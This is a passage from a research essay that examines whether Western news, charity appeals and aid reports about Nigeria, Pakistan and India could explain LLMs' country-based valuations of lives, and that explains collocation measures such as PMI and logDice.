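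War reporting is harder to classify because it makes coverage more negative and also describes people in danger. The word "killed" appears in reports about victims and in reports about killers, but only reports about victims are likely to make a reader think of rescue. A useful measure of need therefore has to count words for victims, hunger, shelter and relief, while the sentiment score covers bad news in general.

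### Has coverage changed?

Bunce (2016), in *The International News Coverage of Africa*, found a marked improvement, in contrast to the flat trend in American newspapers. Bunce compared 1994 and 2013 reports by the three big news agencies, AFP, AP and Reuters, on eight of the most populous countries in sub-Saharan Africa, including Nigeria. Humanitarian stories fell from 17.3 per cent of the subjects covered to 1.9 per cent, and in 2013 no article in the sample focused on famine, drought or disease. Business stories rose from a fifth to more than a third, almost entirely because of Reuters. Reports on conflict also increased, from 63 to 97.

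Bunce also had people judge the tone of articles with "Africa" in the headline from British, American, Canadian and Australian newspapers. They marked 52.7 per cent of the articles from 1994 as negative, and 31.7 per cent of those from 2013.

Bunce's figures compare only two years, so it's difficult to tell from them whether humanitarian reporting declined for good. The Rwandan genocide happened in the first year, although humanitarian stories fell steeply even without the articles related to it. The second year came just before the Ebola epidemic, which pushed disease back into the news. If the decline did last, the vocabulary of need would be concentrated in older articles and the vocabulary of violence would be more common in recent ones. A model trained on an archive covering several decades would learn from both.

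More recent research has mostly measured aspects of coverage other than tone. The University of Cape Town's *Global Media Index for Africa* (2024) used over 1,000 online articles to score 20 news organisations, including non-Western ones such as China's Xinhua. It scored each out of 100 on its range of topics, its range of sources, the number of countries it covered and the depth of its reporting. The overall average was 52.55. Scores for range of topics were low, from 29 for *The Washington Post* to 57 for *The Guardian*, because most articles were about politics, poverty, corruption and similar subjects. Every organisation scored between 80 and 97 on avoiding stereotypes, though the researchers caution that they judged only the surface meaning of the articles.

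Even carefully worded news could leave a model with strong associations if it covers a narrow range of topics. A fair and accurate report on a cholera outbreak in Nigeria puts "Nigeria" close to "cholera" just as an unfair one does. If news organisations rarely publish anything else about the country, the two words will often appear together, even if no journalist has used a stereotype.

*Disrupting or Conforming* (Madrid-Morales, 2025) used software to group by topic about 250,000 videos that international broadcasters posted on YouTube between March 2023 and February 2025. Mentions of Africa clustered around particular news events and were concentrated on North Africa. Most of the broadcasters, including newer ones from outside Europe and North America, repeated existing patterns of coverage, but the Chinese state broadcasters covered more sport and diplomacy and gave a mostly positive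 picture of the continent. The published findings do not include percentages for topics, so they can't show how common coverage of aid or conflict was.

Oyedepo and Bamigbolayin-Afolabi (2025), in *Dataset on International Media Representation of Africa*, classified stories about Africa on the CNN and BBC websites and found that 53.4 per cent were straight news. They suggest that this format makes the stories sound serious and urgent, but an article's format is weak evidence of how the article presents a country.

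### Nigeria

The averages for Africa may not fit Nigeria, because Bleich and colleagues left out articles that named a country without using the word "Africa". Nigeria appeared in only 8 per cent of the articles they kept. In the election coverage that Wilke, Ferreira and colleagues (2024) studied for *The Cost of Media Stereotypes to Africa*, only about a tenth of the articles on Nigeria's election mentioned the continent. If other coverage is similar, Bleich and colleagues' study, the biggest of how American newspapers write about Africa, left out most of the newspapers' articles about Nigeria.

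The articles that named particular countries were more negative than the rest, with an average tone of −0.44 compared with +0.11. This suggests that text about Nigeria may be more negative than text about Africa in general. However, Bleich and colleagues drew their list of countries from topics in the articles they had already scored as negative, which biased the comparison towards this result.

Wilke and colleagues provide the most direct figures on Nigeria. They used Google's software to score the tone of English-language coverage of elections in seven countries. The software classed 50 per cent of articles on Nigeria's 2019 election as negative, compared with 40 per cent of those on Malaysia's 2018 election. For articles from seven international news organisations, including the BBC, CNN and Reuters, the figures were 69 and 48 per cent. Digital Content Next, a publishers' trade body, reports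 from the same study that "violence" or "violent" appeared in 4.4 per cent of headlines about the Nigerian election and 0.1 per cent of those about the Malaysian one.

Headlines probably exaggerate how negatively Western newspapers write about Africa. Brookings' *Exploring media sentiment around Africa* compared the headlines of articles about Africa in *The Economist*, *The New York Times* and other newspapers with the articles' opening paragraphs, and the headlines were significantly more negative. When a language model is trained on whole articles, many more of the words come from the body than from the headline.

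Wilke and colleagues were writing for Africa No Filter, a group that campaigns against stereotypes of Africa. They treat Nigeria and Malaysia as equally risky countries and attribute much of the gap to stereotypes. But in their own table, Nigeria scored −1.9 and Malaysia 0.3 on an index of political stability that runs from −2.5 to 2.5, so journalists in Nigeria had more unrest to report. They accept that real events may explain part of the difference in headlines about violence. Whether the journalists exaggerated hardly matters for the first link of the hypothesis, because a model trained on their articles would learn from the same words either way.

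Their results also show that an African average is a poor guide to any one country. Across all news sources, 36 per cent of articles about South Africa were negative, compared with 55 per cent for Kenya. That gap is almost twice as large as the one between Nigeria and Malaysia.

American television gives a similar impression. Adegbola, Skarda-Mitchell and Gearhart coded 643 reports about Nigeria on ABC, CBS and NBC for *Everything's negative about Nigeria*. Negative coverage predominated in both 2005–2009 and 2010–2014, and most reports covered single events with little background. In Nothias's sample, Nigeria received more articles than any other country, mainly because of a car bombing during the anniversary celebrations in Abuja that killed at least ten people. The attack was the subject of 24 British articles, more than twice as many as the next most covered story.

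News about Nigeria therefore appears to be more negative than news about comparable countries, and to include a good deal of violence. GPT-4o nevertheless ranked Nigerian lives first, so Nigeria poses the same problem for the sentiment explanation as Pakistan. But these studies support the need explanation less than the general picture of Africa might suggest. Stories about elections, bombings and corruption do not obviously portray people who need rescue, and none of the studies counted how often words for hunger, aid or relief appear near Nigeria's name.

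### From newspapers to a training corpus

Nearly all of this evidence comes from news, and from a small part of it. In Scott's review, 38 of the 43 studies of American newspapers included *The New York Times*. Of the 31 studies of British newspapers, 21 included *The Guardian*, but only one included *The Sun*, which had far more readers. Only 24 of the 163 studies in the review looked at anything other than news and feature films. Seven of those looked at material from aid organisations, which may be an important source of the vocabulary of need, and two looked at textbooks.

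A corpus collected from the web also contains football reports, encyclopaedia entries, travel blogs, company pages and fiction. Much of its text about Nigeria will be by Nigerians, whose newspapers and online forums are largely in English. These sources may portray the country quite differently. When the Norman Lear Center (2017) counted mentions of African countries on American television in one month, Nigeria was among the five most mentioned in entertainment programmes but not in the news. Since sport and culture were the most positive themes in American newspapers, a corpus with more of both would probably have a more favourable tone than any of the news samples.

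Repetition also changes the balance of coverage in a training corpus. Bunce points out that most news organisations have no correspondents in Africa and rely on news agencies for their reports. A Reuters sentence about Lagos can therefore appear on hundreds of websites. A study of four newspapers might count it once or not at all, but a training corpus could contain every copy unless the developer removes duplicates.

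Researchers also differ in what they count. Most of these studies score or tag whole articles, so if an article mentions Nigeria in its second paragraph and famine in Somalia in its twentieth, the study will record Nigeria and famine together. Measures of collocation avoid much of this problem by counting only words that appear close to the country's name.

Newspaper samples are probably a better guide to differences between topics than to overall tone. A report on a massacre will usually be more negative than a report on a malaria clinic, wherever it appears. But the average of −0.14 depends on the mix of topics, which is probably where a newspaper archive and the web differ most.

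## How South Asia and aid are written about

Pakistan and India rank second and third in GPT-4o's choices, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 ranks them next to each other in the reverse order. If wording produces these valuations, Western texts should portray the two countries similarly in whatever way affects the models' valuations. For the need explanation to hold, many texts must also link both countries to hunger, rescue and relief. Charities and aid agencies, which write mostly about these subjects, may be a larger source of such text than ordinary news.

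### Pakistan as a security story

Yousaf (2015), in *Representations of Pakistan*, compared 112 stories about Pakistan from the American agency AP with 165 from China's Xinhua. The stories date from the month before and the month after the Pakistani army began Operation Zarb-e-Azb, an offensive against militants near the Afghan border, in the summer of 2014. Two coders answered yes-or-no questions about each story, such as whether it suggests that urgent action is needed to deal with terrorists. Yousaf grouped the questions into five frames. A story scores 0 on a frame if every answer is no and 1 if every answer is yes. The table gives the average scores.

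| Frame | AP | Xinhua |
|---|---|---|
| Terrorism threat | 0.46 | 0.33 |
| Domestic politics | 0.13 | 0.19 |
| Economic consequences | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| International relations | 0.07 | 0.14 |
| Social life | 0.05 | 0.14 |

The coders marked 87 of the 112 AP stories (78 per cent) as negative and 13 as positive. Xinhua covered the same country in the same weeks, but 76 of its stories were negative and 75 positive. Yousaf attributes much of the difference to China's close alliance with Pakistan. The negative share of AP's stories fell from 87 to 67 per cent once the offensive began.

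The terrorism score is hard to interpret in terms of the need explanation, because one of the questions behind it is whether the story presents Pakistan as a "victim/accomplice" of terrorists. A yes can mean either, and only a victim would need help. In Yousaf's own reading of the stories, AP tended to present Pakistan as an accomplice, while Xinhua presented it as a victim after the offensive started.

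The economic score also covers only the costs of terrorism and of fighting it, because Yousaf dropped a question about trade agreements whose answers did not fit statistically with the rest. A low score therefore doesn't show how often AP wrote about Pakistan as a growing market. None of the five frames covers poverty or natural disasters, even though the offensive drove more than a million people from their homes. The coders marked one AP story from that summer, about the refugee crisis and the spread of polio, as neutral. American newspapers' articles about disease in Africa had a similarly mild tone.

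Other research on Pakistan has also concentrated on security. *The “Good” Muslims*, by ICMPA, a media research centre at the University of Maryland, examined 13 American newspapers in two periods, one starting on the day of the September 11 attacks and the other covering 2006. Khan (2014), in *The image of Pakistan in prestigious American newspaper editorials*, collected 130 editorials from 1999 to 2007 to test whether newspapers became more favourable to Pakistan when it became an American ally against terrorism. Researchers who choose their dates by attacks, alliances and offensives will find a lot of coverage of terrorism, just as those who studied Rwanda in 1994 found a lot of coverage of genocide.

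The newspapers in the ICMPA study portrayed some Pakistanis as victims. According to Pakistan Press Foundation's *NEW STUDY*, a summary of the findings, articles often presented women as the victims of men, and men as cruel or even as possible terrorists. Such articles put words for victims and words for threats near "Pakistan", and a count of the words around the name would include both without showing that they describe different people.

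### Is India framed the same way?

In a review of earlier research, Yousaf reports that American news about the conflict between India and Pakistan treated Pakistan more as a foe than as a friend, and drew attention to Islam while playing down Hinduism. Yousaf also cites a 2011 ranking of countries by how the media describe them that placed Pakistan in the bottom tier with Afghanistan, Iraq, Somalia and Syria.

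Coverage of disasters in India and Pakistan seems to be more alike. Solman and Henderson (2019), in *Flood disasters in the United Kingdom and India*, compared how five British newspapers covered two floods in late 2015, one in the Indian city of Chennai and one in Northern England. They found 57 reports on Chennai in six weeks and 710 on Northern England in just over one. The reports on Northern England told personal stories and focused on people's feelings. Those on Chennai described a dramatic event with anonymous victims and treated flooding in India as normal. They also cite a study of television news by the media scholar Stijn Joye, which found that reports on a disaster in Pakistan presented its victims as similarly distant.

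Their conclusions about style are based on 33 headlines and a close reading of five articles, one from each newspaper. They chose the articles they thought best showed each newspaper's approach, so the five illustrate the contrast but cannot show how common it is.

Direct comparisons of the two countries are harder to find. *Understanding Indian and Pakistani Cultural Perspectives and Analyzing U.S. News Coverage* (Kark, 2013) compares American reports about two rape victims, Mukhtar Mai in Pakistan and Jyoti Singh Pandey in India. Because it uses only one case from each country, any difference in the reports could come from the crimes and their aftermath as easily as from the way journalists see India and Pakistan.

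Social media offers a larger sample, written partly by Indians and Pakistanis themselves. *Longitudinal Multi-Dimensional Analysis of India-Pakistan Conflict Discourse on Reddit (2019-2025)* (2026) relates the framing of Reddit comments to their sentiment in Indian-leaning forums, r/pakistan and general forums. In the general forums, the statistical model predicts that 5.0 per cent of comments with a military framing are positive, and 5.1 per cent of those with a humanitarian framing. In the Indian-leaning forums, the predicted shares are 9.4 per cent for military framing and 14.3 per cent for humanitarian framing. Comments about suffering in the general forums were thus about as positive as comments about fighting, which is another reason to measure need and sentiment separately.

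Positive comments were not necessarily kind. One of the highest-scoring positive comments on r/pakistan celebrated the firing of missiles. A program that scores such a comment as favourable to Pakistan classifies its tone correctly, but the comment is unlikely to teach a model that Pakistanis need saving.

This evidence is much thinner than the evidence on Africa. Yousaf's 277 stories cover two months, while Bleich and colleagues scored 139,012 articles published over 25 years. None of the South Asian studies compares the tone of articles about Pakistan and India with that of an ordinary newspaper article, so there is no equivalent of the African score of −0.14. None measures how often the press writes about India's economic growth, which would be the obvious contrast with Pakistan. Bangladesh barely appears outside research on disasters and charities.

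The limited evidence suggests that newspapers treat Pakistan and India more differently on security than on disasters. GPT-4o places the two countries side by side, but Pakistan should be well below India if hostile security coverage strongly lowered a country's value. Pakistan's position fits better with something the countries share. This could be the way newspapers write about their floods and earthquakes, or it could equally be that both are much poorer than the United States, Japan or the European countries on the chart.

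### Which disasters make the news

In May 1999 a storm in India killed a reported 278 people and affected 40,000. On the same day a student wounded six classmates at a school near Atlanta. American television networks covered the shooting at length and ignored the storm. About a year earlier, when there was less competing news, the networks had covered an Indian storm that killed 250 people and also affected 40,000. The American ambassador declared that earlier storm a disaster two days later, and its victims received US government relief, while the victims of the 1999 storm received none.

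*News Droughts, News Floods, and U.S. Disaster Relief* (Eisensee and Strömberg, 2007) uses the two storms to introduce an analysis of 5,212 natural disasters from 1968 to 2002. About a tenth of these appeared on the networks' evening news, and about a fifth received American relief. The worst disasters attract both reporters and relief, so comparing the disasters that made the news with those that did not would be misleading. Eisensee and Strömberg needed something that affects coverage but is unrelated to how much help the victims need, so they used the dates of the Olympic Games and the number of minutes that news programmes gave to their top three items.

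A disaster during the Olympics was about five percentage points less likely to make the news and six points less likely to receive relief. From such differences, the study estimates that coverage raises the chance of relief by around 70 points, with a wide margin of error, for disasters that barely make or barely miss the news. It puts the average effect over all disasters much lower, at no more than 16 points, based on a direct comparison of covered and ignored disasters that allows for the numbers of people killed and affected.

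The networks also preferred some kinds of disaster, covering around 30 per cent of earthquakes and volcanic eruptions but less than 5 per cent of epidemics, droughts and food shortages. Other things being equal, a food shortage had to kill about 39,000 times as many people as a volcano to have the same chance of coverage, and an African disaster had to kill about 45 times as many as a European one. Asian disasters made the news more often than African ones, but only because more of them were the kinds the networks preferred.

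These figures come from American television before 2003. *Social and Genetic Ties Drive Skewed Cross-Border Media Coverage of Disasters* (Fetzer and Garg, 2025) also found uneven coverage in a much wider analysis, which followed 3,769 disasters through more than 135 million articles from 466 news sources in 123 countries. Foreign coverage of the affected country rose by 7.4 per cent in the three days after an earthquake and by 1.3 per cent after a storm, but there was no reliable increase after floods, droughts or extreme temperatures. This matches the thin coverage of Pakistan's floods in 2010 and suggests that news archives contain less about South Asia's floods than their effects warrant.

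The number of deaths matters too, but deaths in some countries lead to more coverage than deaths in others. Fetzer and Garg trained a statistical model on the coverage and used it to predict coverage of imaginary storms. In German media, a storm that killed 100 people in Bangladesh would increase coverage about as much as one that killed 43 in Italy or 62 in Mexico. In Indian media, 45 deaths in Bangladesh would have the same effect as 100 in Italy or Mexico. The model accounts for only about 19 per cent of the variation in coverage, so the exact numbers are not reliable, but German and Indian media both respond more to deaths in countries they have closer ties with.

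The German figures resemble an exchange rate between lives, but they run in the opposite direction to GPT-4o's. Bangladesh was not on GPT-4o's chart, but Italy was, and it ranked below both Pakistan and India. If a model learned the value of a life from how much journalists write about each death, a model trained mostly on Western news would favour Italians.

The need explanation is compatible with unequal coverage, because it depends on what the text about a country contains and not on how much of it there is. Pakistan could receive little coverage per death and still appear mostly in stories about people in danger. The Kashmir earthquake of 2005 killed 3.5 times as many people as the earthquake in the Iranian city of Bam two years earlier but drew about the same media interest, according to a report that Solman and Henderson cite. The Kashmir articles would still have connected Pakistan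 with collapsed buildings and rescue teams. Because coverage is unequal, researchers could test the hypothesis by comparing countries with similar needs and different amounts of text.

### Who acts and who receives in charity appeals

Charity appeals are the most obvious place to find a country's name next to a request for help. Researchers who study them usually record who appears in the pictures and whether they are active, like a doctor treating a patient, or passive, like a mother waiting in a clinic. They may also record whether the people are named and whether they are visibly suffering. Critics also ask whether the appeal explains why people are poor or leaves readers to assume that poverty is just how things are there.

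Girling and Adesina (2024), in *Charity Representations of Distant Others*, collected every charity advertisement in 17 British weekend newspapers from March to August 2021. Of the 363 advertisements, 187 were for overseas causes, and these contained 541 images. For a companion study of fundraising by post, with the same main title, Adesina and Girling (2025) gave small donations to nine large charities and analysed the 589 images in the mail they received over the following year. The table shows how they classified three groups of people from poorer countries.

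| People in the image | Newspapers: passive | Newspapers: active | Post: passive | Post: active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One child | 88 | 6 | 64 | 10 |
| Mother and child | 61 | 0 | 76 | 11 |
| Male professional or leader | 1 | 28 | 14 | 25 |

All six active children in the newspapers were collecting water. The studies do not record whether an appeal explains the causes of poverty, so they do not answer the critics' question.

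Girling and Adesina compared their results with Nandita Dogra's study of British charities' messages from 2005 and 2006. Children made up 42 per cent of the characters in Dogra's sample and 21 per cent in Girling and Adesina's sample from 2021. Dogra classed nearly half of the children as active, because many were playing or studying. The share in 2021 was far lower, but such judgements are subjective, and the two studies may have defined "active" differently.

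Images of obvious suffering have become less common. Girling and Adesina classed 11 per cent of the newspaper images as "pitiful", meaning that they showed people who were visibly ill, hungry, crying or hurt. An earlier study found 34 per cent in British advertisements between 2011 and 2014. Almost all of the 11 per cent came from one leaflet by the charity Sightsavers, which had three such images and appeared 20 times. Only 4 of the 589 images sent by post were pitiful. An appeal can present people as needing help without showing them in distress, so a list of words about misery would probably miss much of the language modern charities use.

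The geography of the appeals does not fit GPT-4o's ranking well. Africa accounted for 56 per cent of the newspaper images and 51 per cent of those in the post, while Asia accounted for 6 and 12 per cent. Yemen, Ethiopia and Kenya appeared most often in the newspapers. India was in the top ten with 16 images, most likely because of an appeal during its Covid crisis that spring. Pakistan and Nigeria were outside the top ten, so each had at most seven images, the number for the country in tenth place. In the post, Nigeria had 17 images and Bangladesh 16, while Pakistan and India were outside the top ten.

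If charity appeals alone determined whom a model prefers to save, models should strongly prefer to save Yemenis and Ethiopians, but neither country was among the eleven that Mazeika and colleagues tested. Among the tested countries, the appeals distinguish Nigeria and India from Europe and the United States, but they don't explain why Pakistan came second. However, the samples cover only about a year, and a sample from the autumn of 2010 would surely have contained many more appeals for Pakistan.

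Where aid goes only partly explains the emphasis on Africa. Adesina and Girling note that Africa received 33.6 per cent of global aid in 2021 and Asia 23 per cent, a much smaller gap than the one between their shares of the images. Christian Aid worked in 14 countries, half of them African, but 72 per cent of its images were of Africa. A model trained on such appeals could therefore link Africa to need more strongly, and South Asia less strongly, than the distribution of aid would justify.

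These studies examine pictures, but a model trained on text learns only from the words around them. The accompanying text named the country for 74 per cent of the newspaper images but only 47 per cent of those sent by post. Text that doesn't name the country cannot strengthen an association with Nigeria or Pakistan, although it may strengthen one with "Africa". Printed leaflets may also never reach the web. Charities' websites and emailed appeals that supporters repost are more likely to end up in a training corpus, and their wording could be different. In text, the closest equivalent to the active and passive categories is whether Pakistanis are the subject of verbs such as "build" and "treat" or the object of verbs such as "help" and "save".

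### Agency reports and ReliefWeb

Aid agencies also write for each other, in a drier style and at much greater length. Many of their reports are on ReliefWeb, a website run by the United Nations' humanitarian office. It gathers material from agencies, governments, charities, universities and news organisations, and sorts it by country and crisis.

Zhang and Oussalah (2026), in *Causal Evidence Extraction and Triangulation in Crisis Reports using Large Language Models*, give some idea of the size and contents of crisis reporting on aid. They searched for English reports from 2000 to 2024 that mention "cash assistance", which means giving people in a crisis money instead of goods. After limiting the results to four types of disaster and five types of source, they still had 8,029 reports, from which a language model extracted 19,568 statements about the effects of aid. Droughts accounted for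 5,999 of these, floods for 5,461, epidemics for 4,412 and earthquakes for 3,696.

That order is almost the reverse of the order of television coverage. This may be partly because agencies hand out cash more readily in a drought than after an earthquake. Still, a corpus that includes ReliefWeb would contain a lot about the slow disasters and floods that journalists neglect, and floods are a large part of aid agencies' work in Pakistan and Bangladesh.

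The reports also describe aid as working. When Zhang and Oussalah combined the statements about cash assistance and food, giving equal weight to each pairing of disaster and source, they estimated that 91 per cent described an improvement. Agencies have an incentive to report success, which Zhang and Oussalah list among the possible biases of their source. The optimism helps the need explanation, because a report that cash payments helped families eat associates a country with people whom outsiders can save, whereas news of a famine associates it with suffering.

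Zhang and Oussalah also warn that ReliefWeb's coverage varies by place and language. Crises in which many international agencies work are likely to produce more English reports than crises that a government handles alone. If television coverage makes American relief more likely, it probably also leads agencies to write more reports about that relief, so a disaster that the networks ignored could get little mention in either the news or agency reports.

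Even a large archive is small compared with a training corpus. If the 8,029 reports averaged 5,000 tokens each, they would contain about 40 million tokens, or less than a thousandth of one per cent of the 5.93 trillion used to pretrain the Olmo 3 models. The full archive is much bigger, but its share of the text about each country matters more. India has an enormous English-language press, a film industry and many software companies, so its name also appears in other contexts. The same number of flood reports would therefore make up the smallest share of the training text for India, a larger share for Pakistan and the largest for South Sudan.

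## How word patterns in text become associations in a model

A model may associate floods more strongly with India or with South Sudan, depending on whether the number of flood reports or their share of the text about each country matters more. Linguists face the same problem when they measure collocation, the tendency of words to appear together, and different formulas can rank the two countries in opposite orders.

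### Four measures of collocation

The simplest measure is raw co-occurrence. A researcher chooses a window, such as five words on either side of a country's name, and counts how often "aid" appears inside it. Raw counts favour common words. *A Lexicographer-Friendly Association Score* (Rychlý, 2008) lists the words that appear within five words of "break" in a large sample of British English, and "the" comes first with 11,781 occurrences.

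Common country names cause the same difficulty. *Richer Countries and Richer Representations* (Zhou, Ethayarajh and Jurafsky, 2022) estimated how often each country's name appears in the training text of BERT, an early language model from Google, and found a correlation of 0.82 between that frequency and the size of the country's economy. The raw count of "aid" near a rich country's name could therefore be high simply because the name appears so often.

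Pointwise mutual information (PMI) compares the count with what chance would produce:

$$\text{PMI}(x,y) = \log_2 \frac{P(x,y)}{P(x)\,P(y)}$$

Here $P(x,y)$ is the probability that the two words appear together, and $P(x)$ and $P(y)$ are their separate probabilities. A PMI of 0 means that the words appear together as often as chance predicts, and each extra point doubles the ratio of the actual probability to the chance one. *Word Association Norms, Mutual Information, and Lexicography* (Church and Hanks, 1990) proposed a version of PMI as a cheaper and more objective alternative to asking thousands of people which words came to mind.

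An invented example shows how the measures differ. Suppose a corpus has a billion words, one in 10,000 of them is "aid", and the window has ten word positions. A country that appears 20,000 times has 200,000 positions around its name, and "aid" would fill 20 of them by chance. A country that appears a million times has ten million positions, and "aid" would fill 1,000 of them by chance.

| | Rarely mentioned country | Often mentioned country |
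|---|---|---|
| Mentions | 20,000 | 1,000,000 |
| "Aid" expected nearby | 20 | 1,000 |
| "Aid" found nearby | 160 | 2,000 |
| PMI | 3 | 1 |
| Log-likelihood | 386 | 783 |
| logDice | 5.4 | 5.9 |

The country mentioned more often has more than twelve times as many co-occurrences with "aid", but its association with the word is weaker. A word near its name is twice as likely as usual to be "aid", while a word near the other country's name is eight times as likely.

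PMI is unreliable when counts are small. If a third country appeared only 500 times, "aid" would be expected to appear near it 0.5 times by chance. A single article about a cyclone that used the word four times near the country's name would give it a PMI of 3, the same as the rarely mentioned country's score from 160 co-occurrences. In Rychlý's lists, "hoodoo" had one of the highest PMI scores for "break" after appearing near it only three times, while "down", which appeared near it 2,472 times, was not in the top fifteen. Church and Hanks dealt with this by ignoring any pair that occurred five times or fewer.

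The log-likelihood score measures how badly the assumption of independence fits the counts:

$$G^2 = 2 \sum O \ln \frac{O}{E}$$

The sum runs over four cases (both words present, only one, only the other, neither), with $O$ as the observed count and $E$ as the count expected by chance. Dunning, in *Accurate Methods for the Statistics of Surprise and Coincidence*, recommended tests of this kind because older ones assumed a normal distribution, which works poorly for the rare events that make up much of real text. But the score also grows with the amount of evidence, so duplicating every document in the corpus would double the score without changing how strongly the words are associated. According to Moore, in *On Log-Likelihood-Ratios and the Significance of Rare Events*, researchers widely use the score to measure the strength of an association, but that use is controversial.

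Rychlý proposed logDice:

$$\text{logDice} = 14 + \log_2 \frac{2 f_{xy}}{f_x + f_y}$$

where $f_{xy}$ is the number of co-occurrences and $f_x$ and $f_y$ are the total counts of the two words. Because the size of the corpus is not in the formula, researchers can compare scores from different corpora. The documentation of the search tool Sketch Engine recommends it for corpora of many billions of words, where older measures become too skewed to be practical.

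logDice has a serious drawback for comparing countries, because its score depends on how often each name appears. The rarely mentioned country would need about 218 co-occurrences with "aid", or 1.1 per 100 mentions, to match the score of 5.9 that the often mentioned country gets with 0.2 per 100. PMI with a minimum count is therefore the best of the four measures for comparing how strongly a word is associated with different countries.

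### What next-token training rewards

PMI also has a direct meaning for a model that predicts text. A very simple model might look only at whether a country's name is nearby. Before it has learned anything about countries, it gives "aid" a probability of 1 in 10,000 everywhere. Near the rarely mentioned country's name, the correct probability is 160 in 200,000, or 8 in 10,000.

Pretraining reduces $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives to the word that appears. With logarithms to base 2, raising the probability of "aid" eightfold lowers this quantity by 3 each time the word appears, which equals the pointwise mutual information (PMI). For the often mentioned country, the reduction is 1.

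The loss rises slightly at every position where some other word appears, because the model has moved probability away from that word. After subtracting these increases, the total reduction in loss across the corpus is about 280 for the rarely mentioned country and about 560 for the often mentioned one, almost the same two-to-one ratio as between their log-likelihood scores. PMI thus describes how far training should eventually shift the probability, and log-likelihood describes how much learning that shift reduces the total loss. A model with limited capacity might learn the weaker association first, because it is useful more often.

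Researchers knew about the link between prediction and PMI before large language models existed. A word vector is a list of numbers that represents a word, and the program word2vec learned such vectors by predicting which words appear near each other. In 2014, Levy and Goldberg proved that one version of it implicitly factorises a table of PMI scores. *Correspondence Analysis and PMI-Based Word Embeddings* (2024) gives the result as

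$$\mathbf{e}_i \cdot \mathbf{o}_j \approx \log \frac{P(i,j)}{P(i)\,P(j)} - \log n$$

where $\mathbf{e}_i$ is the vector for a word, $\mathbf{o}_j$ is the vector for a neighbouring word, and $n$ is the number of random pairs that the program contrasts with each real pair. The proof assumes that the vectors are at least as long as the vocabulary, although later work relaxed the conditions, as *InfiniteWalk* (2020) explains.

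Word2vec gives each word one vector, whatever sentence it appears in, but a language model's prediction depends on all the preceding text, so the word2vec result does not carry over directly. *On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction* (Zhao and Thrampoulidis, 2025) derives a counterpart for a simplified model of next-token training. Training again factorises a table, but this one pairs words with whole preceding contexts, and each entry records only whether the word ever follows the context. The result describes the limit that training approaches if it continues indefinitely, where a context that "aid" follows once counts as much as one it follows a thousand times. Real training stops well before that limit, so these frequencies may still matter.

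Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, examined how models' word predictions change during training, using more than 1,400 saved versions of models with between 14 million and 12 billion parameters. Early in training, the probabilities that the models gave to words tracked how common each word was. Later they tracked how common pairs of words were, then triples, and so on up to sequences of five. In larger models, the probabilities moved further away from the frequencies of short sequences. Word frequency, sequence frequency and the similarity in meaning between a word and its context together explained up to 98 per cent of the variation in the probabilities.

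Simple statistics account for much of what these models predict, but counts of word pairs describe their predictions better early in training than late. The evidence on countries is also indirect, because Michaelov and colleagues tested the models on sentences with no capitalised words after the first, so almost none of them can have contained a country's name.

### How much exposure a model needs

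In *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) counted how often the two halves of a fact, such as "France" and "Paris", appear in the same stretch of training text. They tested whether the model represents the relation between them linearly, meaning that one simple transformation leads from any country to its capital. As a check, they altered the model's internal representation of one subject and recorded whether the model gave the answer for a different subject instead.

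The more often the two terms in a relation's facts occurred together, the better a linear representation captured the relation, with a correlation of 0.82. The frequency of either term alone was a weaker predictor. Nearly perfect linear representations appeared once a relation's pairs had occurred together in the training data an average of about 1,000 times for OLMo-7B, 2,000 for GPT-J and 4,000 for the smaller OLMo-1B. It made little difference whether a model reached that number early or late in training.

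A country like Nigeria would meet these thresholds. The corpus for the OLMo models has about two trillion tokens, roughly 2,000 times the size of the invented corpus. At the same rate, even the rarely mentioned country would have around 300,000 co-occurrences with "aid". Exposure could still matter for very small countries or unusual phrases. Models can also learn an association from far fewer co-occurrences without forming a clear linear representation of it. Given a few examples, OLMo-7B named the right constellation for 84 per cent of stars, although the stars and their constellations had co-occurred only about 21 times on average.

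Merullo and colleagues studied only factual relations. They left looser associations, such as the one between pilots and men, for future work, and an association between Pakistan and rescue is one of these. *Seeds of Stereotypes* (2024) is closer to this case. It counted racial and gender terms near the names of diseases in a very large collection of web text, and found them near only a small proportion of disease mentions. Since models are known to show racial and gender biases on medical subjects, they may be able to learn strong associations from a small part of their training text. If so, aid reports could affect a model's associations with Pakistan even if most text about Pakistan is about something else.

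### Indirect associations

Two words can also become associated without appearing together. In word vectors made from Wikipedia, the months of the year form a circle in calendar order. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, removed every co-occurrence between two months from the table of word statistics, and the months still formed a circle. This happened because many other words vary with the seasons. For example, "ski" appears more with "December" than with "August". A handful of strongly seasonal words was enough to recover the order of the months.

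They found the same circle in large language models, and co-occurrence statistics predicted its shape well. But they removed the month pairs only for word vectors, so it is less certain that a large model's associations would also survive the removal. *Structure Before Collapse* (2026) examines whether next-token training can organise words by meaning without relying on co-occurrence.

If associations between countries and suffering work the way they do for the months, a model could link Nigeria to "rescue" even if the two words rarely appear together. It would be enough for "Nigeria" to appear near "cholera" and "flood", and for those words to appear near "rescue" in text about other places. Counting a single word near a country's name could then badly underestimate the association, so a researcher would do better to count a broad set of related words.

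In *World Properties without World Models*, Barenholtz (2026) measured how much information about places such associations contain. Barenholtz used simple statistical models to predict the latitude and longitude of 39,585 places around the world, either from word vectors for each place's name or from the internal activity of a language model. Word vectors explained 50 to 59 per cent of the variation, and Llama-2-7B's internal activity explained about 87 per cent. For places with their own Wikipedia article, vectors that a similar program, Wikipedia2Vec, had learned for the article explained 79 per cent.

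Most of Llama's advantage came from putting places in the right country. Within countries, every method ordered places poorly. Word association is therefore quite informative at the country level, which is the level that matters for the hypothesis, although a large model clearly adds to it. Some of the associations are unexpected. Names of places further east were closer to British spellings such as "learnt" and "organising", and names of places further west were closer to American universities. These results show what information a model contains, but not whether the model uses it when making a choice.

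Associations may also spread from one country to another. Zhou and colleagues found that BERT represented rarely mentioned countries as more alike than frequently mentioned ones. Haiti's representation was very similar to those of 59 other countries, compared with 21 for France. How often a country was mentioned explained only 8 or 9 per cent of the variation in similarity. Still, a model that barely distinguishes between two poor countries could apply what it learned from text about one to the other.

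### What collocation misses

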